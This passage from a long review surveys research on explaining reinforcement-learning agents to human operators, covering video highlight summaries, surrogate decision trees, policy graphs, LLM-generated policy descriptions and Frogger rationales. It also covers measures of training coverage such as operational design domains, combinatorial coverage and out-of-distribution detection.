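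With six groups of about 12 people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, it makes sense that people notice a mistake on the screen more readily than a missing scene. A missing scene is also ambiguous: a five-clip summary might leave out red lights because the car gives them too little weight or because five near-collisions scored higher. Correct clips didn't reassure everyone either, since almost half of the participants who had seen the paddle act correctly in critical states still chose to take control in a similar one.

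These summaries are designed to leave out routine behaviour. An operator who watches five narrow escapes learns little about how long a delivery robot usually takes or whether it blocks corridors, and might think a generally safe robot is reckless. Amir and Amir, who noticed that their participants sometimes justified a choice by citing a single event in a clip, recommend telling viewers how likely each situation is.

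### Examples from which viewers can work out the rest

Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, chose examples according to what a viewer could learn from them. Each example shows a state and the agent's action in it. Given a set of examples and a model of how the viewer generalises, one can calculate the policy the viewer would expect the agent to have. The best summary of a given length is the set of examples that makes this expected policy as similar as possible to the agent's real one.

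Choosing M is the difficult part. A viewer might use imitation learning, predicting that the agent will do what it did in the most similar example. Or the viewer might use inverse reinforcement learning, inferring the agent's goal from the examples and working out how to reach it. If the examples show an agent walking to blue squares, a viewer who infers that goal can predict the agent's path on a grid that looks nothing like the ones in the examples.

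In simulations, the two models usually needed different examples. Lage and colleagues simulated HIV treatment, with an agent that decides when to give each of two drugs. On the questions they later asked people, a program that imitated similar cases predicted 67% of the agent's actions from a summary designed for imitation, but only 33% from one designed for inferring goals.

Each of 147 online participants then saw one summary and predicted nine further actions. In the HIV task, people were right 45% of the time with the imitation summary and 33% with the other, while guessing would give 25%. The imitation summary matched how people made their predictions, since 78% described looking for similar cases and only one person described inferring a goal.

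The other task used a grid of coloured tiles, where guessing would be right 20% of the time. Participants did about equally well with either type of summary (38% and 37%). Those who described inferring the agent's goal got 66% of their predictions right, compared with 27% for those who described imitation. But these groups had only 20 and 11 people, and those who had understood the agent probably found it easier to write about its goal. Some participants wrongly thought the agent was heading for the middle of the screen, even though the instructions had said that only the colours of the tiles mattered to it.

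Even with the better summaries, people incorrectly predicted more than half of the agent's actions. An operator could hardly rely on such summaries to predict individual actions, but they might be enough for a coarser judgement, such as which of two agents is better.

### Telling good agents from bad ones

Amir and Amir asked people to make that judgement. They trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, which then averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Forty online participants watched summaries of two agents at a time, with the points hidden, and chose the one they wanted to play on their behalf. They earned ten cents for each correct choice. Every participant compared agents using HIGHLIGHTS clips, random clips and the first five clips of each agent's play, which are what someone with limited time would see by watching from the start.

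The odds of a correct choice were 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the first clips, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. For example, if 60% of choices were correct with random clips, about 78% would be correct with HIGHLIGHTS. The advantage over random clips was significant only for the 400-game and 2,000-game agents, but it appeared for all three pairs in a second experiment with 48 people.

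The first clips misled participants most when they compared the 200-game and 2,000-game agents, the pair that should have been easiest to compare. Amir and Amir think this happened because the best agent took more risks early in the game, which participants saw as a fault. An operator who watches a robot only for its first ten minutes might make the same mistake.

The second experiment also tested HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. For the hardest pair, the two weaker agents, participants' odds of choosing correctly were about four times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with the basic method. Participants often mentioned seeing the 200-game agent get caught. The two methods did not differ significantly for the other pairs.

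In the second experiment, people chose significantly better with HIGHLIGHTS clips than with random ones but were no more confident in their choices. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers of a short summary may think they have seen enough because they don't know what it left out.

People can pick the agent that will score more points without understanding how it plays. Huber and colleagues tested both abilities. One of their agents was trained with the usual points, another with rewards only for power pellets, and a third with an extra penalty for being caught by ghosts. The agents were neural networks that worked from the pixels on the screen, whereas Amir and Amir's used seven hand-made features.

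The 133 participants were split into four groups. Two groups watched HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips and two watched random clips, in which common situations are more likely to appear. One group of each pair also saw saliency maps, which highlighted in green the parts of the screen that contributed most to the agent's decision. Comparing the groups could separate the effect of choosing the clips from the effect of explaining the decisions in them.

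Participants judged which agent was better in each of three pairs. They also selected up to three objects that seemed most important to each agent's strategy, gaining points for right answers and losing them for wrong ones.

| Group | Better agent chosen | Object score, all three agents |
|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 54% | 1.5 |
| Random clips with maps | 65% | 0.7 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips | 70% | 2.5 |
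| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips with maps | 71% | 2.6 |

People who saw only random clips did little better than chance at choosing an agent. In the groups without maps, people chose significantly better with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, but the difference was smaller in the groups with maps and could be due to chance (p = 0.18). For the objects, the choice of clips made a significant difference with and without maps. The study therefore confirmed the 2018 result for neural networks and found that well-chosen clips also help people understand what an agent is trying to do.

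The object scores should be read with some caution because two of the researchers decided beforehand which objects counted as right, based on their knowledge of the agents' training. Huber and colleagues acknowledge that an agent rewarded for power pellets doesn't necessarily look at the pellets when it decides where to go.

The saliency maps did not significantly improve either result, though with maps, people who saw random clips chose the better agent somewhat more often (p = 0.06), and people who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips wrote somewhat better descriptions of the strategies (p = 0.09). Most participants never mentioned the maps when they explained their answers. In pilot tests, agents whose highlighting covered many parts of the screen had not yet learned what was important, but some participants thought they were good because they seemed to take in more information. Huber and colleagues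 mention an earlier experiment with clearer benefits from reward decomposition, which splits the reward an agent expects by its source.

Later work suggests that video may not be the best way to present this information. For her master's thesis at Washington State University, *The Impact of Different Summaries as Reinforcement Learning Explanations on Human Performance*, Pierson modified HIGHLIGHTS-DIV to also collect data on how Ms. Pac-Man agents interact with the game. In her experiment, 232 participants used a video summary, an explanation built from the data, or both to predict two agents' next moves, identify important regions and risks, and judge the agents' overall abilities. The explanations built from data led to more correct answers than the videos. This may be because data, like a summary in words, can directly show a pattern that viewers of a video have to find for themselves.

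Pierson also found that the trust people reported in an assessment did not directly correlate with their performance. She concludes that researchers should measure trust and effectiveness separately. If a developer chose between two kinds of summary by asking users which they trusted more, the developer could pick the worse one.

### Showing what an update changed

Operators also have to judge whether more training has improved an agent. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) studied this with people who had corrected the agent themselves. The agent moved around a grid with coloured balls, lava and a goal. It gained 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 for a red ball, 3 for stepping into lava and 0.1 for every step.

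In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent and marked the actions they would have done differently. The software then replaced the agent's policy with whichever of several ready-made policies best matched all their corrections so far. In the group that got every update automatically, only 65% of updates improved the agent's average score over 18 test boards.

Of 308 people recruited, the analysis included 280, in four groups:

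- One group only read a notice that the agent had changed, and the new policy took over automatically.
- Another saw the old and new policies side by side on the board where they had given their corrections.
- A third saw the two policies on a random board.
- The last saw them on the board where their scores differed most.

The three groups that saw the policies could accept the update or keep the old policy, and the experimenters had warned them that updates can make an agent worse.

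When an update lowered the average score, people who saw the board with the greatest difference made the right choice 73% of the time. Those who saw the board they had corrected did so only 42% of the time, so they accepted more than half of the harmful updates. Seeing the board they had corrected was better for judging whether the agent had improved on that board. When it had, 90% of people who saw that board chose correctly, compared with 78% of those who saw the board with the greatest difference.

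The comparison with the first group is less informative because its members made no choices. Their rate of "correct choices" is the share of updates that helped, which is the rate people would get by accepting every update. It doesn't measure how well people judge updates without a demonstration.

After the five rounds, participants chose whether they or the agent should play a final game for a bonus. People who had seen the greatest differences handed over to the agent most often, although only the advantage over the random-board group was significant. More importantly, they were the only group in which those who handed over had better agents than those who played themselves, which is what appropriate reliance would look like. Ratings of the demonstrations did not reflect this. Overall satisfaction was about the same in all three groups that saw a demonstration, and people who saw their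 own board gave higher ratings for how well it showed the effect of their feedback.

A board chosen for its large difference can still mislead the user. Suppose a new policy scores 1 point less than the old one on 17 boards and 8 points more on the eighteenth. The new policy is worse by half a point on average, but the user would see only the board where it scores 8 points more.

The software also needs a way to score both policies to find where they differ most. In the experiment, it used the same list of points that participants had. It could have used that list to calculate each policy's average score and shown them which was better, without any demonstration. Demonstrations would help operators more when nobody has written down everything the operators care about, but then the software has to find revealing situations without a true score to work from. Solomon and colleagues did not test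 that case.

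## How can a strategy be put into words, rules or diagrams?

A written rule or a diagram can describe an agent's habits directly, so people don't have to infer them from clips, but the description may be wrong. Researchers have tried copying the agent's policy with a simpler model, drawing it as a graph, and having a language model describe it.

### Simpler models that copy the policy

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action, such as "Is anything within one metre? If so, stop; if not, drive on." To make a tree that copies an agent, researchers run the agent and record each state along with the agent's action. A program finds the question that best separates the states by action and splits the records by their answers. It repeats this within each group until the tree reaches a size limit. The finished tree plays no part in the agent's decisions, but it approximates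 the policy in a form people can read.

A stand-in's fidelity is the share of recorded states in which it gives the same action as the agent:

fidelity = (number of states where the two actions agree) / (number of states recorded).

Suppose a simulated delivery robot has a camera that looks straight through glass. The one-question tree above uses the simulator's exact distances, and researchers compare the two in 1,000 states:

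| Situation | States | Robot | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear floor | 700 | drives on | drives on |
| Wall, box or person ahead | 250 | stops | stops |
| Glass door ahead | 50 | drives on | stops |

The tree agrees with the robot in 950 of 1,000 states, so its fidelity is 95%. But its predictions are wrong at every glass door, so an operator who trusted it would think the robot was safe in an office full of glass doors.

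Adding the question "Is it glass?" would correct the tree, provided the records include what each obstacle is made of. But every added question makes the tree harder to read. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) identifies this trade-off between accuracy and readability as a limitation of such models.

Giving extra weight to states where the robot's Q-values differ widely wouldn't help here, because it hasn't learned to treat glass doors as special, just as the car had never learned about red lights.

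Even harmless disagreements add up over a trip. If the tree has a 95% chance of predicting each step correctly, independently of the others, it has only a 36% chance of predicting all 20 steps of a trip correctly (0.95²⁰).

### A graph of situations and likely moves

A graph can also show where an agent's actions lead. *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023) presents a method called CAPS (Comprehensible Abstract Policy Summaries). Each node of a CAPS graph stands for a group of similar states, and each arrow shows an action and how likely it is to lead to another node.

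One of their examples is Mountain Car, a standard test problem. A car at the bottom of a valley has to reach a flag on the right-hand hill, but its engine is too weak to drive straight up. It has to build up speed by rocking back and forth, and at each step it can accelerate left, accelerate right or do neither. CAPS makes the graph in five steps:

1. A user writes short descriptions that may fit a state, such as "at the bottom" or "moving left slowly", and notes which of them exclude each other. The software records up to 500 steps of the agent's behaviour.
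2. The software scatters artificial data points evenly among the recorded ones and trains a decision tree to tell them apart. Regions with many real points become groups of states. Cutting the tree off at a lower depth gives fewer, broader groups.
3. It marks as critical the 10% of groups where the action probabilities have the lowest average entropy, a measure that Huang and colleagues described for single states.
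4. It draws the arrows. If 40 of the 50 recorded steps in one group lead to a second group, the probability of that move is 80%.
5. It labels each group with the descriptions that fit more than a set share of its states, and joins them with "and" or "or".

To choose the depth in step 2, the software looks for the lowest value of

E + H + λn,

where n is the number of groups and λ sets the penalty for a large graph. H is the average entropy of the actions within a group, which is low if the agent nearly always does the same thing there. E measures how badly the graph's arrows predict the rewards that the agent itself expects.

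One node in the finished Mountain Car graph is labeled "High up on the left slope and Moving left slowly". The agent never accelerates there, and the node lists 47 remaining steps and a 0% chance of failure. An operator can see from this that the agent lets the car roll back down to gain speed. The failure estimates come from a separate neural network, so they could be wrong even where the graph's arrows are right.

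The labels can be vague. In a task where a cart balances a pole, one label includes "cart is either moving left or right", which gives the reader almost no information. An earlier method kept only descriptions that fitted every state in a group, and it found none for the group with this label. CAPS requires a description to fit only a certain share of the states, so a label can be false for the rest. Rare situations may also be missing. If a robot meets a glass door once a week, for example, 500 steps of its behaviour will probably not include one.

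### What people learned from the CAPS graphs

In the first of two studies, Liu and colleagues showed 163 online workers a still image from Mountain Car. Most also saw one of three kinds of graph. They had to find the node that matched the image and then, after learning which node was correct, choose the car's likely next action.

| Material | Workers | Right node | Right action | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
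| No graph | 33 | – | 3% | – |
| Graph without labels | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Graph with pictures | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS graph | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

People interpreted the policy correctly 80% of the time with CAPS and 10% with the next best method, according to the paper's abstract. The figures in the detailed results are 70% and 16%, which is still a large difference.

Workers without a graph did much worse than the 33% expected from guessing among three actions. Common sense evidently misled them, which makes Mountain Car a good test of whether an explanation corrects a wrong expectation. But neither of the other graphs had verbal labels, so the study can't separate the benefit of CAPS's grouping from the benefit of putting words on the nodes. Workers with a graph could also look up the action in it, so the study doesn't show whether they could have predicted the car's behaviour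 afterwards without it.

In the second study, the researchers sent a link to 50 students. The students rated their confidence from 0 to 3, looked at a CAPS graph, and answered questions about the number of steps to the goal, the chance of failure and the agent's action in a given state. They then asked up to three "what if" questions, saw how the agent would behave in each case, and rated their confidence again.

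The abstract reports that confidence rose for 68.2% of users, but the detailed results again differ. For Mountain Car, confidence rose for 21 of 44 people (47.7%) and fell for eight (18.2%). For Gridworld, a simpler navigation task, it rose for 15 of 51 (29.4%) and fell for ten (19.6%). However, 31 of the Gridworld participants started at the top of the scale, so their ratings could not rise.

People who became more confident gave better answers. In Mountain Car, 95% of them correctly stated the number of steps, compared with 75% of those whose confidence fell and 60% of those whose confidence didn't change. This is some evidence that the added confidence was justified. But the study had no comparison group without the graph or the "what if" questions, so it doesn't show what caused the added confidence.

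### Who does what in a team

An operator of several robots also needs to know which robots work together and in what order they do their tasks. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, study teams in which each agent follows its own policy without fully knowing what the others are doing. They record the tasks each agent completes and combine the records into a Hasse diagram, a graph that has an arrow between two tasks only if their order is known.

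Suppose robot 1 clears rubble, then helps lift a beam, while robot 2 puts out a fire, then helps lift the same beam. Robot 3 treats a victim elsewhere. The diagram has arrows from "rubble" to "beam" and from "fire" to "beam". There is no arrow between "rubble" and "fire", because no robot did both and the robots share no clock. "Victim" is not connected to any other task.

Boggess and colleagues prove that their diagram of a single run preserves the order of every agent's tasks. To answer questions, their software compares the diagrams from many simulated runs. If the operator asks when robots 1 and 2 lift the beam, the software searches for the shortest logical formula that distinguishes the moments when they lifted it from other moments. It then fills in a sentence template to answer that the rubble and the fire *must* be dealt with first and that the victim *may* need treatment first.

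When a user asks why the robots don't do the task in a given situation, the software reports which conditions from the successful cases are missing. When a user asks what the robots do after the task, it lists the tasks that directly follow and those that may follow.

"Must" is too strong a word for what the method can establish. If the robots happen to always clear the rubble first, the answer will present this as a requirement, even if they could lift the beam without doing so. "May" can become uninformative. In the largest warehouse test, with four agents and 19 tasks, the conditions for a "when" question contained 153 features, all of them uncertain.

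Runs can also differ too much for one diagram to represent them. In a search-and-rescue test with nine agents, 100 runs produced 100 different diagrams. The number of arrows in a diagram took only six different values. Boggess and colleagues take this as a sign of regular structure, but two diagrams with the same number of arrows can still show the tasks in quite different orders.

The researchers tested the summaries on 20 people, who answered questions such as whether one task must always come before another. On average, they got 4.25 out of 6 right with the new summaries and 3.1 with separate graphs for each agent. The researchers had converted the Hasse diagrams into a table of assignments and a list of ordering rules, so participants didn't have to read the diagrams themselves. Of seven ratings, including satisfaction and trustworthiness, only completeness was significantly higher for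 the new summaries.

In a second study, 21 people used the software's answers to predict what a team of four agents would do. For all three types of question, they made significantly more correct predictions with these answers than with answers from an adapted single-agent method, and they gave them higher ratings on every scale. Boggess and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to the uncertain conditions, which the other method left out. Someone told that a task *may* come next can answer more questions than someone who never hears of it, so a comparison with another method that reports uncertainty would be a harder test.

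### Summaries written by a language model

CAPS needs descriptions from its users and the team explanations need sentence templates, but a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text, can generate its own wording. *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) presents SySLLM, a method that uses such a model to summarise agents. Most of the agents move around MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with tasks such as finding a key and unlocking a door.

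The language model receives a text record of the agent's games and has no access to the agent's network. A program with fixed rules turns each step into text, for example "The agent is facing a locked door with a key to the left" for what the agent observes and "move forward" for what it does. The researchers collected 50 games for each MiniGrid agent in this form, with the rewards, and put them into a prompt. In the prompt, they also explained the environment and the task and asked for a concise summary of the policy. The model was GPT-4 Turbo, which is now several generations old.

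Some records were too long for a single prompt, especially those from Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. The software split these records, had the model summarise each part, and then had it summarise the summaries. A rare event can easily disappear this way, because each round keeps only what seems important.

The same prompt can also produce a different summary each time. In the 2025 version of the method, the researchers generated ten candidates and converted each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They averaged the lists, ranked the candidates by distance from the average, and chose the fifth closest. Candidates near the average tended to be general and those further away more specific, so the fifth was a compromise between the two. This selection doesn't check the text against the agent, so if all ten candidates contain the same false claim, the final summary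 will too.

One summary describes an agent with a very small field of view as following a "right-wall method", in which it moves forward until it meets an obstacle and then turns. The model's summary of an agent that acted at random described unstructured behaviour. This is reassuring, because the prompt described a task with an obvious goal, from which the model could easily have invented a strategy.

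To look for unsupported claims more systematically, the researchers asked graduate students with experience in reinforcement learning to watch two minutes of video of each agent and write their own summaries. They then split the students' and the model's summaries into single claims and compared them, giving 1 for a match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for none. If a student made four claims and the model's summary fully covered three and partly covered the other, its recall for that student would be 3.5 / 4, or 0.875. Precision is the share of the model's claims that the students' summaries supported.

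Average recall was 0.840 and average precision was 0.839. The experts unanimously rejected a claim that one agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles". They also disagreed about what was worth mentioning. The summary of one agent covered 92% of one expert's points but only 50% of another's.

Admoni and colleagues also compared the summaries with performance figures. One summary said that an agent usually took 15–25 steps, and its average over 500 games was 20.25. But a success rate can't confirm a claim about how an agent succeeds. For an agent that had to get past lava, the researchers list the claim "Jumps gap consistently" and support it with a 100% success rate. MiniGrid agents can't jump. "Jumps" may be shorthand for going through the gap, but the success rate would be the same whether the summary meant that or was wrong.

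### Why people can prefer a summary without learning more from it

Admoni and colleagues recruited 200 people online to compare the written SySLLM summaries with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV video clips, and analysed the results of 192. Participants watched two minutes of an agent's behaviour, rated both kinds of summary, and said which better reflected the agent's policy. Of the 192, 75.5% chose the written summary.

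Participants then saw either a written summary or a set of clips and had to pick the agent it described from three short videos. They did this for a goal-directed agent, a short-sighted one and a random one. Both groups did better than guessing, and their results did not differ significantly for any of the agents. The 2025 version says that the written summaries "match or surpass" the clips on this task, but the published tests support only "match".

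The two tasks measure different things, since people can find a summary clear and convincing even if it lacks the details that distinguish one agent from another. For the short-sighted agent, readers of the text were significantly more confident in their choice than viewers of the clips, but not significantly more accurate. An operator who gained confidence in this way might check the robot less often without understanding it any better.

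The identification task may also have been harder for readers, who had to match words to a video, while the other group matched video to video. An equal score could therefore mean that the text contained more useful information. It would be fairer to have both groups predict the agent's next action in new situations. The team study had the opposite result for its summaries, with better answers but almost no difference in ratings.

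One participant said that the agent seemed to turn at random corners in the video and that the summary explained why. But the language model had only a record of what the agent observed and did, and many policies could have produced the same turns, so the model could describe the pattern correctly and still give the wrong reason for it.

### Explaining a frog's moves with human reasons

In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) studied an agent playing the arcade game Frogger, in which a frog has to cross a busy road and then a river by jumping between logs. They proposed to explain the agent's moves "as if a human had performed the behavior". They treated this as a problem of translating the state of the game and the agent's move into an English sentence.

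For *Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019), 60 people played the game, which paused while they explained each move aloud. The researchers trained a neural network on over 2,000 of these moves and their explanations. For a move forward, for example, the network gave the reason that the path ahead was clear and therefore safe. It had learned what a person would say after such a move, and its training used no information about how an agent chooses its moves.

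The researchers then showed 128 people videos of five moves, each with three explanations. People rated the network's explanations higher than randomly chosen human ones but lower than the best human ones. One of the statements they rated was "This rationale helped me understand why the agent behaved as it did." But human players had made the moves in the videos, so there was no agent whose reasons the explanations could reveal.

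In another experiment, 65 people compared a version of the network that received only the 7 × 7 squares around the frog with one that received the whole board. The whole-board version gave longer explanations that seemed to reflect planning ahead, and 48 people said it made them more confident in the agent, while 15 said this of the other version. But the researchers had found that a reinforcement-learning agent could play well while seeing only a limited area. Whole-board explanations for such an agent could mention a distant log that it had never seen.

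Participants wanted to use the explanations in ways that only work if the explanations are faithful to the agent's reasoning. One said that knowing the agent's plans would help catch its mistakes early, and another wanted to find and fix the faulty step in its reasoning. With these explanations, they could end up correcting reasoning that the agent never did.

Ehsan and his co-authors acknowledge that the rationales don't necessarily reveal how the agent decides. They chose the term "rationale" for explanations that sound like what a human would say. In the 2017 paper, they argue that people often lack full access to their own reasons too, and that we still learn something from the explanations people make up. Their method is fast and needs no technical knowledge from the user. They suggest adding other kinds of explanation where accuracy matters more.

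The comparison with people is only partly convincing. A colleague's account of a decision may be wrong, but it comes from the mind that made the decision, and we have a lifetime of experience in judging such accounts. The Frogger explanations come from a separate network, which could produce equally fluent explanations for an agent that acted for completely different reasons. These explanations may make a game character more pleasant to work with, but they are a poor basis for deciding when to take over from a robot.

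In 2017, the researchers checked whether the explanations suited the situation by writing rules, based on what 12 players had said, that determined which explanation fitted which move. The network's sentences matched the right rule in 69% to 80% of cases on three maps, compared with 17% to 20% for always using the most common rule. This shows that the network usually gave a plausible reason for the move, which is not the same as giving the agent's actual reason.

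In a further test, described in *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020), 53 people watched three agents explain their moves. One gave human-like reasons, one only announced its moves, and one displayed numbers. People found the human-like reasons more satisfying. *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance* (2020) instead measures how well people perform a task, noting that the Frogger work mainly measured how well people felt they understood the explanations.

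To find out whether an explanation is faithful, experimenters have to test the agent itself, just as removing shadows could have checked MindfuL's labels. If the explanation is that the frog moved right to avoid a truck, they can remove the truck and see whether the frog still moves right.

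## How can a system measure how far its training covers a task?

An operator may know how a robot drives without knowing whether it has trained in conditions like the current ones. Training can only be complete for a particular task, so any measure of coverage has to compare the training with either a list of conditions that engineers draw up in advance or the system's current sensor readings.

### The conditions a system is meant for

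Engineers call a list of this kind an operational design domain (ODD). *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) traces the concept to automotive safety, where it means the conditions in which an automated driving system is supposed to operate safely. The ODD of a self-driving shuttle might be one city district, in daylight, on dry or wet roads, at up to 40 km/h. When snow falls, the shuttle is outside its ODD even if it drives well. A vague ODD makes coverage impossible to judge, and *Specifying Operational Design Domain in Autonomous Driving for Comprehensive Data Evaluation* warns that without precise ODDs, it remains unclear whether driving datasets represent real conditions.

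In aviation, the ODD applies to the learned component of a larger system, such as a network that finds the runway in camera images. In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects developers to check whether the data for such a component are complete with respect to its requirements and its ODD. One way is to divide the range of conditions into boxes and count the examples in each. With ten bands of altitude and four times of day, for instance, there are 40 boxes, and an empty one is a gap. EASA doesn't say how many examples a box needs. It expects developers to assess completeness case by case, with several methods and usually a lot of expert judgement.

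EASA also wants the data to be representative, meaning that it follows the right distribution. All 40 boxes could contain examples even if 90% of the data came from low altitude at noon.

Issue 02 is still the latest finished version. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) dates the proposed Issue 03 to 3 June 2026. When it released the draft, EASA (2026) asked for comments by 12 August and said the new issue would also cover reinforcement learning. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* reports that the agency's first proposal for formal specifications, from November 2025, leaves out reinforcement learning for now. Developers of reinforcement learning agents therefore have only a draft to follow.

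Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, found that data can cover most of a variable's range and still be unrepresentative. They analysed simulated near-collisions between aircraft and divided each variable into bands. For the other aircraft's relative altitude, the data filled 89.65% of the bands. But most of the data placed the other aircraft within 500 feet above or below, while the target distribution extended to about 2,800 feet in each direction. The researchers measured this mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which was 1.04. They count 0.5 or more as a failure. For the time until the aircraft would be closest, the data filled every band and the divergence was only 0.0002.

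These ratings depend on several choices. EASA sets no threshold, so the researchers chose the limit of 0.5 themselves. They also assumed the target distribution for altitude, and they acknowledge that real encounters cluster around small differences in altitude, so the data may be better than the rating. An empty band would make the divergence infinite, so they give each empty band a probability of one in a million. An empty band that should hold 1% of the data then adds 0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.000001), or about 0.09. With a probability of one in a billion, it would add about 0.16. Whether a developer passes or fails could therefore depend on this number, which has nothing to do with the aircraft.

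A standard statistical test doesn't solve the problem. EASA suggests the chi-squared test, among others, but with datasets this large the test rejected every variable, including the one that matched its target almost perfectly.

Representative data can also be the wrong data to train on. If a robot encounters ice on one day a year, a representative dataset will contain almost no examples of it, although the robot's operator may care more about that day than about the other 364. Developers may have to collect far more examples of ice than the robot will ever encounter, and then correct for the excess when they estimate how often the robot will succeed.

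### Counting combinations of conditions

Checking one condition at a time misses gaps that appear only when conditions occur together. Software testers have long had this problem with programs that fail under a particular mix of settings, and researchers have adapted their solution, combinatorial coverage, to machine learning. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines it as

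coverage = |Dₜ| / |Uₜ|,

where Uₜ is the set of all valid combinations of t values, each from a different condition, and Dₜ is the set of those combinations that occur in the data. The vertical bars mean the number of combinations in a set.

Take a robot whose ODD has three conditions: weather (clear or rain), light (day or night) and ground (road, grass or sand). It has trained in four kinds of scene: clear-day-road, clear-day-grass, rain-day-road and clear-night-road. For pairs of values (t = 2), the record looks like this:

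| Conditions | Pairs in training | Missing pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Weather and light | clear-day, clear-night, rain-day | rain-night |
| Weather and ground | clear-road, clear-grass, rain-road | clear-sand, rain-grass, rain-sand |
| Light and ground | day-road, day-grass, night-road | day-sand, night-grass, night-sand |

The training covers 9 of 16 pairs, or 56%. An operator who wants to send the robot down a road on a rainy night can see from the table that it has never trained in rain at night. A list of single conditions would miss this gap, because the robot has trained in rain, at night and on roads. The gap could matter a great deal, since a wet road reflects headlights, and training on dry roads at night or wet roads by day would not have prepared the robot for that.

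The figure of 56% doesn't tell the operator whether tonight's job falls in the gap. For this, the training has to be compared with the job itself instead of the whole ODD. If A is the training data and B describes the job, the share of the job's combinations that are new is

new share = |Bₜ \ Aₜ| / |Bₜ|,

where Bₜ \ Aₜ contains the combinations found in B but not in A. The rainy night on a road has three pairs, one of them new, so the result is 1/3. For a courier who drives only on roads by day, in clear weather and rain, there are five pairs and all of them are in the training data, so the result is 0. The same four scenes are complete training for the courier, at least as far as pairs are concerned, and incomplete for the night trip.

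Covering every pair of values is more practical than covering every full combination, but it can leave large gaps. Ten conditions with three values each have 59,049 full combinations but only 405 pairs, so testers can realistically cover all the pairs. In the robot's ODD, six well-chosen scenes would cover all 16 pairs but only half of the 12 full combinations. The robot's training might include rain by day on grass, rain at night on roads and clear weather by day on roads, but no rain by day on roads.

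Some evidence links coverage to performance. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) credits Lanus and colleagues with the comparison between two datasets and reports their finding that a dataset with greater coverage led to a better model. It also notes that Kuhn and colleagues have used combinations of features to explain a system's output. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (2023) suggests in its title that the link between coverage and errors also depends on how the data are represented. Metric learning moves examples of the same class closer together, which can bring out differences that matter for the task.

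EASA asks developers to evaluate a trained model's performance across all pairs of ODD parameters. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) go further and require at least one test scenario for every relevant combination of all the parameters. To keep the number manageable, they remove combinations that are physically impossible or can't lead to a collision, such as two aircraft far apart in altitude and only seconds from passing each other. In a case study on a collision-avoidance system, this reduced the space to be checked by roughly 60%.

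The method also produces a list of missing combinations, which engineers can turn into new simulations. Operators could use the list too, to see which conditions to avoid. But the list can only be as detailed as the bands the engineers chose. If everything from dusk to a moonless midnight counts as "night", a robot that has trained only at dusk will appear to have covered the whole band.

### Comparing an input directly with the training

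Engineers often use machine learning because they can't write down every condition that matters. EASA, for example, recognises that nobody can list every possible background in an image. Researchers have therefore developed measures that compare a new input directly with the training data. They call unfamiliar inputs "out-of-distribution". They usually compare the network's activations, φ(x), rather than the pixels, because two photographs of the same street may have very different pixels.

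The simplest measure is the distance to the nearest training examples:

d(x) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x₍ₖ₎)‖,

where x₍ₖ₎ is the kth closest training example. With k = 10, for example, the distance is small only if at least ten training examples are close by, so a single freak image can't make the new one seem familiar. MindfuL's count of similar experiences is a close relative of this measure. A distance of 7.3 means nothing on its own, so developers compare it with the distances of familiar images that they kept out of the training. If 99% of those have smaller distances, the new image is unusual.

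Distances between activations can only reflect differences that the network has learned to detect. The robot from the previous section, whose camera looked straight through glass, would have nearly the same activations in front of a glass door as in an open corridor. The distance would be small, so the situation would look familiar. Measuring distances between pixels instead doesn't necessarily help, because a harmless change in brightness could then affect the distance more than a small but dangerous obstacle.

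Density estimation measures how crowded the training data are around the new input. A common estimate is

p(x) = (1/n) Σ K(φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)),

where the sum runs over all n training examples and K is a bump-shaped function that is highest at zero. Each training example adds a small hill, and p(x) is the height of the landscape at the new input.

A cheaper method summarises the examples of each class by their average μ and their spread Σ, and calculates

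M² = (φ(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ),

the square of the Mahalanobis distance. It measures how far an input is from the average relative to how much the training data vary in that direction. Suppose images have an average brightness of 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and an average of 50 visible edges with a standard deviation of 2, and the two vary independently. An image with brightness 120 and 50 edges is two standard deviations from the average, so M = 2. One with brightness 100 and 60 edges has M = 5 and is much more unusual, although it is only 10 units away from the average instead of 20.

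Researchers disagree on which family this method belongs to. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) treats it as a density method, while *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) lists it under distances. For data with a single bell-shaped distribution, the choice makes no difference. The logarithm of the density is a constant minus M²/2, so density and distance rank inputs in the same order.

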